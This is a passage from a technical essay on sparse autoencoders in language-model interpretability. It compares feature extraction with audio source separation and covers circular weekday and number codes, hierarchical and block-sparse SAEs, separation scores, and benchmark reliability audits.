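The more serious problem is that a single word can activate many unrelated features at once. "Paris" at the beginning of a sentence may activate features for France, cities, capital letters, proper nouns and the start of a sentence. These features share a cause, the word, but they aren't parts of one thing. In a room, by contrast, a sound from one source, such as a slamming door, doesn't usually trigger a sound from another, such as a violin. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives an idea of how much individual words matter. For each latent, it identified the 30 tokens on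 which the latent was strongest on average. Depending on the model, layer and data, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked latents got more than half of their total activation from those tokens.

Luo and colleagues found that slow latents become active more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, while fast ones do so on nouns. Several slow latents could therefore start on the same full stop because the model gathers context there, even if they don't belong together.

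Grouping by common onset would also separate some latents that belong together. In the absorption example, the latents for "starts with S" and "short" share a feature but activate at different times.

### Telling a shared cause from a coincidence

A good test would first need to account for the word on which the latents start. Suppose "bank" is one token in 10,000, and latents A and B each start on half of its occurrences and nowhere else. Each then starts on one token in 20,000. If they were independent across the text, they would start together on one token in 400 million.

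| | Start together on | Compared with independence across all text | Compared with independence among uses of "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follows the financial meaning, B follows an unrelated property such as being the subject of the sentence | 1 token in 40,000 | 10,000 times as often | equally often |
| A and B both follow the financial meaning | 1 token in 20,000 | 20,000 times as often | 2 times as often |

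Across the whole text, both pairs look strongly related. Among uses of "bank" alone, only the second pair starts together more often than expected by chance. Researchers should therefore compare latents within uses of the same word and look for pairs that keep starting together across many words.

Timing still can't separate features that writers tend to introduce together. A French quotation in an English article starts both "French" and "quotation", and both end at the closing quotation mark, so comparing their endings wouldn't separate them either. The researcher would have to write passages that vary the two properties independently, with French and English text both inside and outside quotation marks. If the two latents respond to one feature, they should still start together in every passage, whereas if they respond to two, each should sometimes start alone. For "dog" and "animal",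 a sentence about a cat would start "animal" alone, but no sentence would start "dog" alone, which would show that "dog" implies "animal".

An intervention could then test whether the two latents have a common cause inside the network. If suppressing one latent in an earlier layer prevents both from starting, while suppressing other equally active latents does not, the two probably depend on the same earlier computation. That alone wouldn't justify grouping them, because the network might compute "dog" and "animal" from the same information about the word. But combined with the written passages, this test would distinguish latents that only start on the same word from latents that function as one in the network.

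Splicing unrelated documents together at random would provide a useful control. At each join, the topic, style and sometimes the language all change at once, although no feature causes the others. Unrelated latents should start together at the joins only as often as expected from their separate rates. If a grouping method links them anyway, it is responding to the join.

Lubana, Bhalla, Luo and their colleagues did not run this experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Luo and colleagues came closest, because they tracked a latent's signal after the latent became active and compared original documents with spliced ones. But they tracked one latent at a time, so their test measures how long a signal lasts and can't show whether two latents became active for the same reason.

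## Is there anything like harmonicity among features?

Harmonicity can sort the parts of a sound without comparing them over time. A listener who hears partials at 200 and 400 Hz can expect others at 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz. The same physical law applies to voices and violins, and a single number, the fundamental frequency, determines the whole series.

An equivalent of harmonicity for features would be a rule for predicting, from a few atoms, where in activation space to find others that belong with them. The closest structures in trained networks are codes that use several directions for one quantity, hierarchies of general and specific features, and groups of atoms that are active together.

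### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two features that are independent or never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped the atoms of an SAE by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in calendar order. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, respectively.

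They then tested whether models use such circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. On the token for the starting day, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 Small also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

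Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this and found seven separate states instead. When they moved an early activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Clock times shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, and "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving off the circle changed it by one or two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, weekdays formed seven clusters with nothing between them.

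If there are only seven states, an SAE with one latent per day may describe them well, and the circle is a relation between the seven atoms. This relation resembles harmonicity because the atoms for Monday and Tuesday would determine a plane and an angle, and turning by the same angle five more times would give the other days. But the rule would only be approximate. Equally spaced days would be 51.4 degrees apart, while the gaps Gupta and colleagues measured ranged from 44.3 to 59.8 degrees, which is up to 16% off equal spacing. Listeners tolerate a mistuning of only about 2% for most lower partials.

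### Numbers with several periods

Numbers provide a closer parallel. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers from 0 to 360 and measured how often each pattern in the activations repeated. The clearest periods were 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten, and a straight line for overall size. Their model of the activation for a number a is

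h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where the matrix C gives each of the nine terms in the brackets its own direction. A line plus one circle would be an ordinary helix, and this is a helix with four circles.

A number's position on one circle can determine its positions on others. For example, 37 is 0.7 of the way around the circle with period 10. Doubling 0.7 gives 1.4 turns, so 37 must be 0.4 of the way around the circle with period 5. Multiplying 0.7 by five gives 3.5 turns, so 37 must be halfway around the circle with period 2. Several directions therefore belong to one variable. The three circles have frequencies 10, 20 and 50 times that of the slowest circle, which has period 100, just as partials are multiples of a fundamental. This comparison is an inference, and it depends partly on the choice of 100 as the longest period.

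The circles also make addition simple, because adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 37 + 25, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 0.7 and 0.5 of a turn. They add up to 1.2 turns, which is the position of 62. In GPT-J, attention layers copy the two helices to the last token, and later layers combine them into the helix of the sum.

To test this causally, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation on that number's token, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The replacement was either the correct activation or an approximation to it, such as the helix or PCA with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the largest rise in any layer.

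| Task | Full activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than PCA, even though PCA picks the directions that capture the most variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. The helix also held for numbers left out of the fit, which is the sort of prediction that harmonicity allows. But PCA did better on three of the six tasks, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix misses.

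### Where the circles come from

The statistics of text may be a common cause of circular codes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry determines the shape of the months' representations in word embedding models.

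The reason is easiest to see from a table of co-occurrences. Let c(d) measure how much more often than chance two months occur together when they are d months apart, and put c(i − j) in row i and column j of a 12 × 12 matrix. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always waves that go around the year a whole number of times k, with eigenvalues

λₖ = Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/12),

where the sum runs over all 12 intervals. If only neighbouring months occur together more often than chance, with c = 1, the eigenvalue is 1.73 for one cycle per year, 1 for two cycles and 0 for three. Word embeddings roughly keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Apart from a constant, those are the sine and cosine that go around once, and together they form a circle.

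Karkada and colleagues report that the shape remains even when no sentences in the data mention two months together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the season, that also affects many other words. This fits the idea of a law, since one cause has effects throughout the data.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. A cycle such as the calendar gives sines and cosines, but the positions of stars and planets in the sky have the symmetry of a sphere and give a different set of functions. The general law is therefore about symmetry. To get a specific prediction from it, a researcher must first know which words form a family and what symmetry that family has.

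### General features first

Hierarchy also allows predictions, because an active "dog" feature means that "animal" must be active too. Standard SAEs handle such pairs badly, since absorption lowers their loss. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tries to recover both levels with matching pursuit, an algorithm that Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced to signal processing in 1993. It subtracts the offset b from the activation, calls the result the remainder r, and repeats three steps:

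1. Find the atom dⱼ with the largest dot product with r.
2. Add this dot product to latent j.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution, (dⱼ · r)dⱼ, from r.

An SAE with this encoder (an MP-SAE) uses its atoms as its only encoder weights. After each round, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the next atom captures something new. The design suits hierarchies where features at different levels are perpendicular, while those at the same level, such as "dog" and "cat", may overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls this arrangement conditional orthogonality.

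A small calculation suggests how the method could discourage absorption. Let "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular unit directions a and d, and suppose that a token contains them with strengths 2 and 1. With the true atoms, matching pursuit picks a, then d, and reconstructs 2a + d exactly. Now replace d with the merged atom m = (a + d)/√2. A standard SAE can still reconstruct the token exactly as a + √2m, because its encoder can learn to compute the coefficient of a from the dot product with a − d. Matching pursuit has to use dot products with the atoms themselves. It picks m first, because m has a dot product of 2.12 with the activation and a has only 2, and after two rounds the squared error is 0.25. Merging therefore adds reconstruction error unless the two strengths keep a fixed ratio, in which case a single merged atom can be exact.

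The method worked on a synthetic hierarchy of 20 features, in which 3 of 11 parents had three children each. When features at the same level overlapped little, two standard SAEs absorbed parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave the children of one parent atoms that pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true directions. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the relation between levels and the relation among children of the same parent. It also did worse when features at the same level overlapped strongly.

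MP-SAEs reconstructed more of the variance in activations from four vision models than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. In CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in the same space, standard SAEs mostly learned latents that responded to only one of the two, while the MP-SAE learned many that responded to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that matching pursuit first removes what is specific to pictures or to captions, leaving what they share in the remainder.

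*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* by Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), a companion paper on images of handwritten digits, shows the order of selection more directly. The first atoms that matching pursuit picked often looked like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. The atoms in the full dictionary overlapped more than those in other SAEs, but the atoms active on any one image overlapped less.

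Better reconstruction may also be a warning sign. In synthetic tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, MP-SAEs exploited overlaps between features and explained more variance as superposition increased, while other SAEs explained less.

Even when it works, matching pursuit doesn't group features the way harmonicity groups partials. It picks atoms in order of how much they explain, so the second atom may be a child of the first or unrelated to it. We can also use the hierarchy only to infer parents from children. "Dog" implies "animal", but we can't infer from "animal" how many kinds of animal the network represents or where their directions lie.

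### Directions that switch on together

A periodic code uses several directions at once, and it may not matter which ones we choose as axes for the plane. Suppose a token names a day of the week with probability p, and the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle. By the formula from the ICA example, the excess kurtosis is 1.5/p − 3 along every direction in the plane. ICA could use this value to identify the plane as unusual, but not to choose a pair of axes within it.

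Independent subspace analysis deals with this by treating the plane as the unit. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, divided the outputs of ICA into small groups and measured the length of each group,

√(y₁² + y₂² + …).

They then looked for the rotation that makes these lengths, rather than the individual outputs, as independent as possible. For weekdays, the length would show that some day is present, and the angle would show which one. On photographs, the method found groups of edge detectors whose joint length stays about the same when an edge shifts slightly, as the response of some neurons in the visual cortex does. Casey and Westner used the same name for their method of sorting the components of a sound recording.

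The method can't find more directions than there are dimensions. To allow for superposition, researchers can divide an SAE's dictionary into blocks and replace the penalty on single latents with a group-sparsity penalty,

λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …),

where ‖z₁‖ is now the length of all the latents in block 1 together. Two latents with strengths 3 and 4 add 7 to an ordinary penalty, but only 5 if they share a block. Rotating them to (5, 0) changes nothing, so the penalty encourages few active blocks without encouraging few active latents inside a block.

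Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trained three versions of this idea, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Two keep a fixed number of the longest blocks and set the rest to zero, and the third uses the penalty. The researchers tested the method on synthetic mixtures of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. A single block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of a feature's contribution, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE, which splits a curved shape among many atoms. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16.

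The most direct parallel with partials comes from InceptionV1, an older vision model with neurons that detect curves at different angles. Each SAE atom covered a narrow range of angles, while one block covered all of them. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into parts that go around once, twice and three times per turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Any closed loop is a sum of such parts, just as any repeating waveform is a sum of partials, so the informative result is that these three account for 89% of the variance.

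Fel and colleagues doubt that blocks suit language as well as they suit images, and expect other kinds of structure to need other kinds of atoms.

### Grouping parts of an image

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) groups the inputs instead of the latents. It divides an image into regions by clustering nearby patches that attend to each other in the model. Two penalties then encourage each latent to respond to a whole region and to only one.

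For each latent and region, let s be the square root of the number of patches in the region where the latent is active. The exclusive-sparsity penalty sums s over all regions for each latent, then squares the total. A latent active on eight patches in one region contributes 8, but one active on four patches in each of two regions contributes (2 + 2)² = 16. The group-sparsity penalty sums s over all latents in a region. Covering eight patches with one latent contributes about 2.8, while dividing them evenly between two latents contributes 4.

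In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Part of that gain follows from the test's design, because the test regions came from the same clustering as the training regions. More independent evidence comes from layer 5, where the share of latents with matching descriptions for images and text rose by 4.3%, even though the penalties applied only to images.

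This is more like the way hearing uses several cues at once than like harmonicity. It also depends on objects being continuous in space. The nearest equivalent in text is a feature persisting from token to token.

### What each encoder assumes

All these designs build in an assumption about the shape of features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies this assumption for standard SAEs by examining which activations can turn a latent on. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to a single feature only if a flat boundary separates that feature from everything else. The first two rows of the table below come from that paper's analysis, and the others follow from the designs described above.

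| Encoder | What it assumes about features |
|---|---|
| ReLU, or JumpReLU, which adds a threshold for each latent | a flat boundary separates each feature from the others |
| TopK | features differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |
| Matching pursuit | features at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular |
| Block-sparse | each feature fits in a flat subspace no larger than a block |

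The weekday circle shows what this means in practice. A flat boundary can cut off Tuesday from the other six days, so a ReLU latent can represent Tuesday. But no flat boundary can have all seven days on one side and the centre of the circle on the other, so no single ReLU latent that reads only this plane can represent "some weekday". The length of a block can. (In GPT-2 Small, the weekdays also share a third direction, which could give a ReLU latent the boundary it needs.)

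Hindupur and colleagues built another SAE, SpaDE, for features that differ in dimension and can't be separated by a flat boundary. It found features that the standard types missed. They conclude that no single design will suit every network. Finding circles or hierarchies with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network organises most of its features that way.

### A different rule for every concept

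The main objection to looking for harmonicity among features is that listeners can rely on one physical law, even for an instrument they have never heard, while the relations above differ from concept to concept. Weekdays form a circle, numbers form a line with several circles, and "dog" and "animal" may simply be perpendicular. A researcher would therefore have to know what kind of concept the atoms represent before knowing which relation to look for.

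All partials vibrate in time, so the ear can compare their frequencies on one scale, but an atom has no frequency until someone chooses a variable to vary. To find a period of 10, Kantamneni and Tegmark had to give the model numbers in order, and Fel and colleagues had to turn a curve through a full circle. Periodic structure is therefore more useful for confirming that directions belong together than for finding which ones do. Engels and colleagues did find circles without choosing a variable, but only a few, and they weren't sure whether others were rare or just hard to recognise.

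Activity is easier to measure than a period, but grouping by co-activation can combine features that merely occur together. The group-sparsity penalty even favors this. Suppose two unrelated features each have strength 1 when active. If they are never active together, sharing a block doesn't change the penalty. On every token where both are active, sharing a block reduces the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Combining them therefore never increases the penalty, provided the block has enough room.

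*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested both approaches on 128 synthetic features, half of them curved. It scored each feature by how much of its contribution a single group could reconstruct, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Features active independently | Features with correlated activity |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped afterwards by activity | 0.60 | 0.41 |
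| SAE, atoms grouped afterwards by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping a trained SAE's atoms by their activity worked fairly well when the features were independent, but simple grouping lost most of its advantage when the features tended to occur together. Grouping by partial correlation, which measures how two latents are related after accounting for the others, lost less. The block-sparse featurizer was unaffected, probably because it also has to reconstruct the activations with a limited number of blocks.

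Some features were split between two blocks, and some blocks contained up to three separate features that each needed only one direction. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%. They also tried mixing blocks of different sizes to stop blocks from merging features, but none of their four versions learned to match the sizes to the features.

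*From Approximation to Emergence* describes an extreme case in which two features always occur together. One block could then hold both and reconstruct them perfectly, with no sign that they had been wrongly merged. Harmonicity is valuable in hearing partly because it still works when two sounds always occur together. Two singers who start and stop together remain separable if their fundamentals are different enough and not in a simple ratio. Co-activation provides no such independent evidence, because it only measures which features occur at the same time.

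Labels can provide outside evidence. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) trained blocks on DINOv3 using outlines of objects in photographs. For each block, a language model then judged whether pairs of the image regions with the strongest responses shared something specific, such as an object, a part or a material. They did in 67.9% of pairs when the labels entered only through the training loss, and in 93.4% with the full method, which also starts blocks along directions typical of one kind of object and adjusts the weights in the loss during training. The full method also helped somewhat with unlabelled kinds of object. The best block for each kind detected 66.1% of the image crops that contained it, compared with 59.2% when the labels entered only through the loss.

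## How could anyone tell that the separation is right?

Audio engineers usually mix their test recordings themselves, so they can compare each output with the original voice, ignoring differences in order, sign and scale.

### Scoring a separated voice

The standard score is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), which Vincent, Gribonval and Févotte (2006), in *Performance Measurement in Blind Audio Source Separation*, defined for this purpose. Treat the original voice s and the estimate ŝ as long vectors with one entry per moment. The score splits the estimate into a scaled copy of the original and an error:

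ŝ = αs + e, where α = (ŝ · s)/‖s‖².

This α makes the error perpendicular to the original. The SDR compares the energy of the two parts in decibels:

SDR = 10 log₁₀(‖αs‖²/‖e‖²).

Suppose two voices, s₁ and s₂, are uncorrelated and equally loud. Their mixture has a signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) of 0 decibels for either voice. An output of 0.8s₁ + 0.2s₂ has an SDR of about 12 decibels for s₁. Doubling the output or flipping its sign doesn't change the SDR. If it isn't clear which voice an output belongs to, the engineer compares it with every voice and keeps the best match. Vincent and colleagues also divide the error into leftover voices, noise and processing artefacts, because listeners often find artefacts the most annoying.

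A score is useless if it allows for too many differences between the estimate and the original. A popular toolkit let engineers pass the original through a filter with 512 adjustable coefficients before comparing it with the estimate. In *SDR*, Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018) removed most of the frequencies from a recording of clean speech, leaving a couple of narrow bands. The toolkit still gave the result 11.6 decibels, because it could filter the original in the same way. Allowing only a change of scale gave a score of −4.7 decibels. Hundreds of papers had relied on the toolkit, often to argue for improvements of about 0.1 decibels.

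SDR is undefined when the original source is silent, because a silent source has no energy. *Conditioned Source Separation for Music Instrument Performances* (2020) therefore also measured how much sound a method produced when an instrument wasn't playing. Most features are absent on most tokens, so any score for latents would need a similar check for latents that activate when their feature is absent.

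Even when computed with the original sources, these scores agree only moderately with human judgement. Gupta (2015) cites correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 in *On the Perceptual Relevance of Objective Source Separation Measures for Singing*. Engineers also run listening tests or count the errors a speech recogniser makes on the separated voice (*30+ Years of Source Separation Research*, 2025).

### Auditory grouping against blind separation

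Known originals also let researchers compare very different methods. Van der Kouwe, Wang and Brown (2001), in *A Comparison of Auditory and Blind Separation Techniques for Speech Segregation*, tested a system based on auditory scene analysis against two blind methods. Wang and Brown's system splits sound into frequency channels and groups the pieces mainly by fundamental frequency. The blind methods were SOBI, which uses correlations over time, and JADE, a form of ICA that uses fourth-order statistics.

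Van der Kouwe and colleagues tested the methods on 100 pairs of sounds, each combining one of ten spoken sentences with one of ten interfering sounds. The auditory system received one mixture of each pair, while the blind methods received two, with the voice and the interference in the ratios 1 : 0.8 and 0.8 : 1. The researchers scored the outputs by the ratio of speech to interference.

The auditory system beat both blind methods only on a steady 1 kHz tone and a siren, which occupy compact regions of frequency and time. It did comparatively badly on random noise and competing speech, which overlap with the target voice in many places. It did worst on one of the female voices, possibly because it tracked the pitch poorly. SOBI did much better than JADE on the tone and on a ringing telephone, whose energy lies in narrow frequency bands. JADE did best on random noise.

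Much of the blind methods' advantage came from the setup, which gave them as many mixtures as sources and had no echoes or delays. The auditory system didn't need these conditions, but the choice of sentences helped it, since every sound in them had a fundamental frequency. Neither set of conditions holds for network activations, which probably have more features than dimensions and have no general equivalent of harmonicity.

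A separation can also be judged by whether it matches what people hear, rather than by whether it recovers the original signals. *Re: CASA problems and solutions* (Bregman, 2001), a mailing-list message, argues that the long-term goal of computational scene analysis should be to reproduce what human listeners achieve. By that standard, a program that separated two singers whom everyone hears as one voice would be wrong, however high its SDR. The same choice of standard arises for features, because the true properties of a text may differ from the properties the network uses.

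### Artificial activations with known features

No one can record a feature by itself. Even if a researcher gives a model only the word "elephant", the activation will also depend on the word being a noun, its position at the start of the text, and many other things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore built SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from known features.

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. 128 family trees contain 10,880 of the features. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent can't be active together. Other features are weakly correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

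Their main score pairs each SAE atom with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, then averages the absolute cosines. As with the SDR, order, sign and scale don't matter. A second score measures how well each latent's activity matches that of its closest feature, which catches false alarms.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on these data. The average cosine ranged from about 0.56 to 0.79, and no type of SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly.

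A conversion to decibels gives a rough idea of how good that is. If an estimate has a cosine of c with the original, its SDR is

10 log₁₀(c²/(1 − c²)),

which is −3.4 decibels for 0.56 and 2.2 decibels for 0.79. An engineer would call that poor separation, although it is far better than chance, which would give a cosine of about 0.15. The comparison is loose because it applies a score for signals to directions.

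Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its artificial activations are sums of sparse features, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model. Even a method that passes could fail on a language model whose activations are not sums of this kind.

### Agreement, probing and interventions

On real models, researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as which latents recur when they train an SAE several times. Chanin cites a study in which only about 30% of features were shared between training runs, which is a bad sign. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the features are right, since every run could learn the same merged "dog" latent.

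Sparse probing uses human-labelled concepts as an outside standard, but it can test only the concepts someone thought to label, and the network's own features may not match them. The test can also be too easy to pass. On the artificial data, classifiers using 16 latents recognised single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, even though the atoms matched the true directions only moderately well.

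Interventions test whether changing a latent has the expected effect on the model. They can reveal errors that agreement would miss. In the spelling study, for example, zeroing the "short" latent showed that it also carried "starts with S". But the test reveals this only if the researcher thinks to check the first letter.

Overlap between feature directions makes the results harder to interpret. If features j and k have unit directions fⱼ and fₖ, raising feature j by δ changes a simple linear readout of feature k by δ(fⱼ · fₖ). With a cosine of 0.3, raising one feature by 2 would change the other's readout by 0.6, even though the second feature hasn't changed.

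In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) reduced this problem by penalising overlap between an SAE's atoms. They then inserted the SAE into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. In one test, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a problem about writing letters. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624 pages. Stronger penalties made such swaps more isolated without reducing accuracy on maths problems. This is encouraging for building models that are easy to edit, but it is weak evidence that the SAE had found the original model's features, because the fine-tuning adapted the model to the SAE.

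### An audit of the benchmarks

SAEBench turns several of these indirect tests into scores, and many papers use it to argue that one SAE is better than another. Chanin audited six of its tests by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the known answers in SynthSAEBench.

Two of the tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, did badly. Liu and Han used the first to compare ICA with SAEs. The second starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much removing the gender latents reduces the bias.

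The table shows how much two SAEs' scores must differ before a single run of each test can reliably distinguish them. These figures come from one SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
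| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Both tests had a worse problem than noise. When they removed 500 latents, their scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, as if training made it worse. On the artificial data, perturbation scores with 10 latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the atoms matched the true features. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE with the correct atoms and latents for 4,096 features. On spurious correlation removal with 10 latents, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

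Sparse probing performed better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of latents. The version with 113 data sets was the most reliable test, but even it did not reliably detect small differences in design. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were larger than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best in each of the three training runs.

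The results on artificial data depend on how closely those data resemble a language model. The falling scores during training don't have this weakness, since they come from SAEs for a real model. The correlation for spurious correlation removal varied a lot between versions of the benchmark. It seems reasonable to disregard Liu and Han's perturbation results and give more weight to their sparse probing results. Nelson and colleagues found differences of at most 0.003 in sparse probing, which are probably too small to mean anything.

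### Adding an adjective

These tests mostly score latents one at a time or in small groups chosen for a task. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) instead examined the whole set of latents active on a word. If latents correspond to separate properties, a yellow shovel should still activate the latents for "shovel", along with those for "yellow".

Bolik and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations with 70 known features. When two features were present, the active latents in wide enough SAEs were close to the union of those active for each feature alone. They then tested real language models, mainly the small Gemma 3 270M, using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives before each, and looked only at the latents active on the noun. Adding compatible adjectives switched off latents that had been active for the plain noun, and the set of active latents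 changed much more than people would say the concept had.

Grouping words by the overlap between their sets of latents recovered human categories such as birds, but slightly less well than grouping them by their original activations. The overlap had almost no relation to people's judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

Some of the instability may come from the network. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows an article, while in "This is a yellow shovel" it follows an adjective, so a latent for the words just before it could correctly switch off. The test also assumes that the model's activations are additive and that the SAE separates them correctly. The artificial data satisfied the first assumption, so the failure on real text could mean that activations for a noun and its adjectives don't simply add, or that the SAE has learned combinations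 of features. Either explanation makes it risky to read a list of active latents as a list of separate properties.

### Is there a true set of features?

Separating mixed voices has a right answer because each voice existed before anyone mixed it with another. Separating a network's features may have no single right answer, because the features exist only as part of the network's activations, and more than one set of features might describe those activations well.

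Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that SAEs don't find a single correct set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse because they duplicated latents the smaller SAE already had, though they could be swapped in for those latents.

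To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. It often split an atom into parts that made sense. For example, it split the "Einstein" atom into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. Some latents in large SAEs also resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "red triangle" latent would resemble separate "red" and "triangle" latents. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and aren't sure that canonical features exist.

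The gaps in small SAEs are weak evidence against a true set of features, since a small dictionary couldn't contain all of a large set. The Einstein result is stronger evidence, but "Einstein" could be a feature in its own right whose direction happens to lie near those of related features. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" describe Max Planck too, so a network that distinguishes the two men needs more than those three features.

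In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that no feature has a negative strength, and that small groups of feature directions don't cancel out. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind can then describe the activations exactly with fewer latents per input, and that one with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least 2K of them for a single input.

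Their example of a tree beside a sidewalk shows why a combined latent loses its advantage when feature strengths vary. Let t and p be the directions for "tree" and "sidewalk". If both always have strength 1, a dictionary with an extra atom t + p can represent the pair with one latent instead of two. But if some scenes produce 2t + p, representing them takes a second latent.

This may be the main difference between the two papers, though neither presents it this way. The strengths of "scientist" and "Germany" might always have nearly the same ratio on the word "Einstein". If so, a combined latent would be sparser, and the theorem wouldn't apply because its assumption about strengths would be false. Nobody seems to have measured how freely strengths vary within particular combinations in real models.

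Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should learn the most common ones first, if its sparsity is suitable. They tested three predictions that follow from this, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features in small SAEs also appear in larger ones | About 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes |
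| SAEs trained on different data share features | Pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features; PCA mostly shared none and at most 15% |
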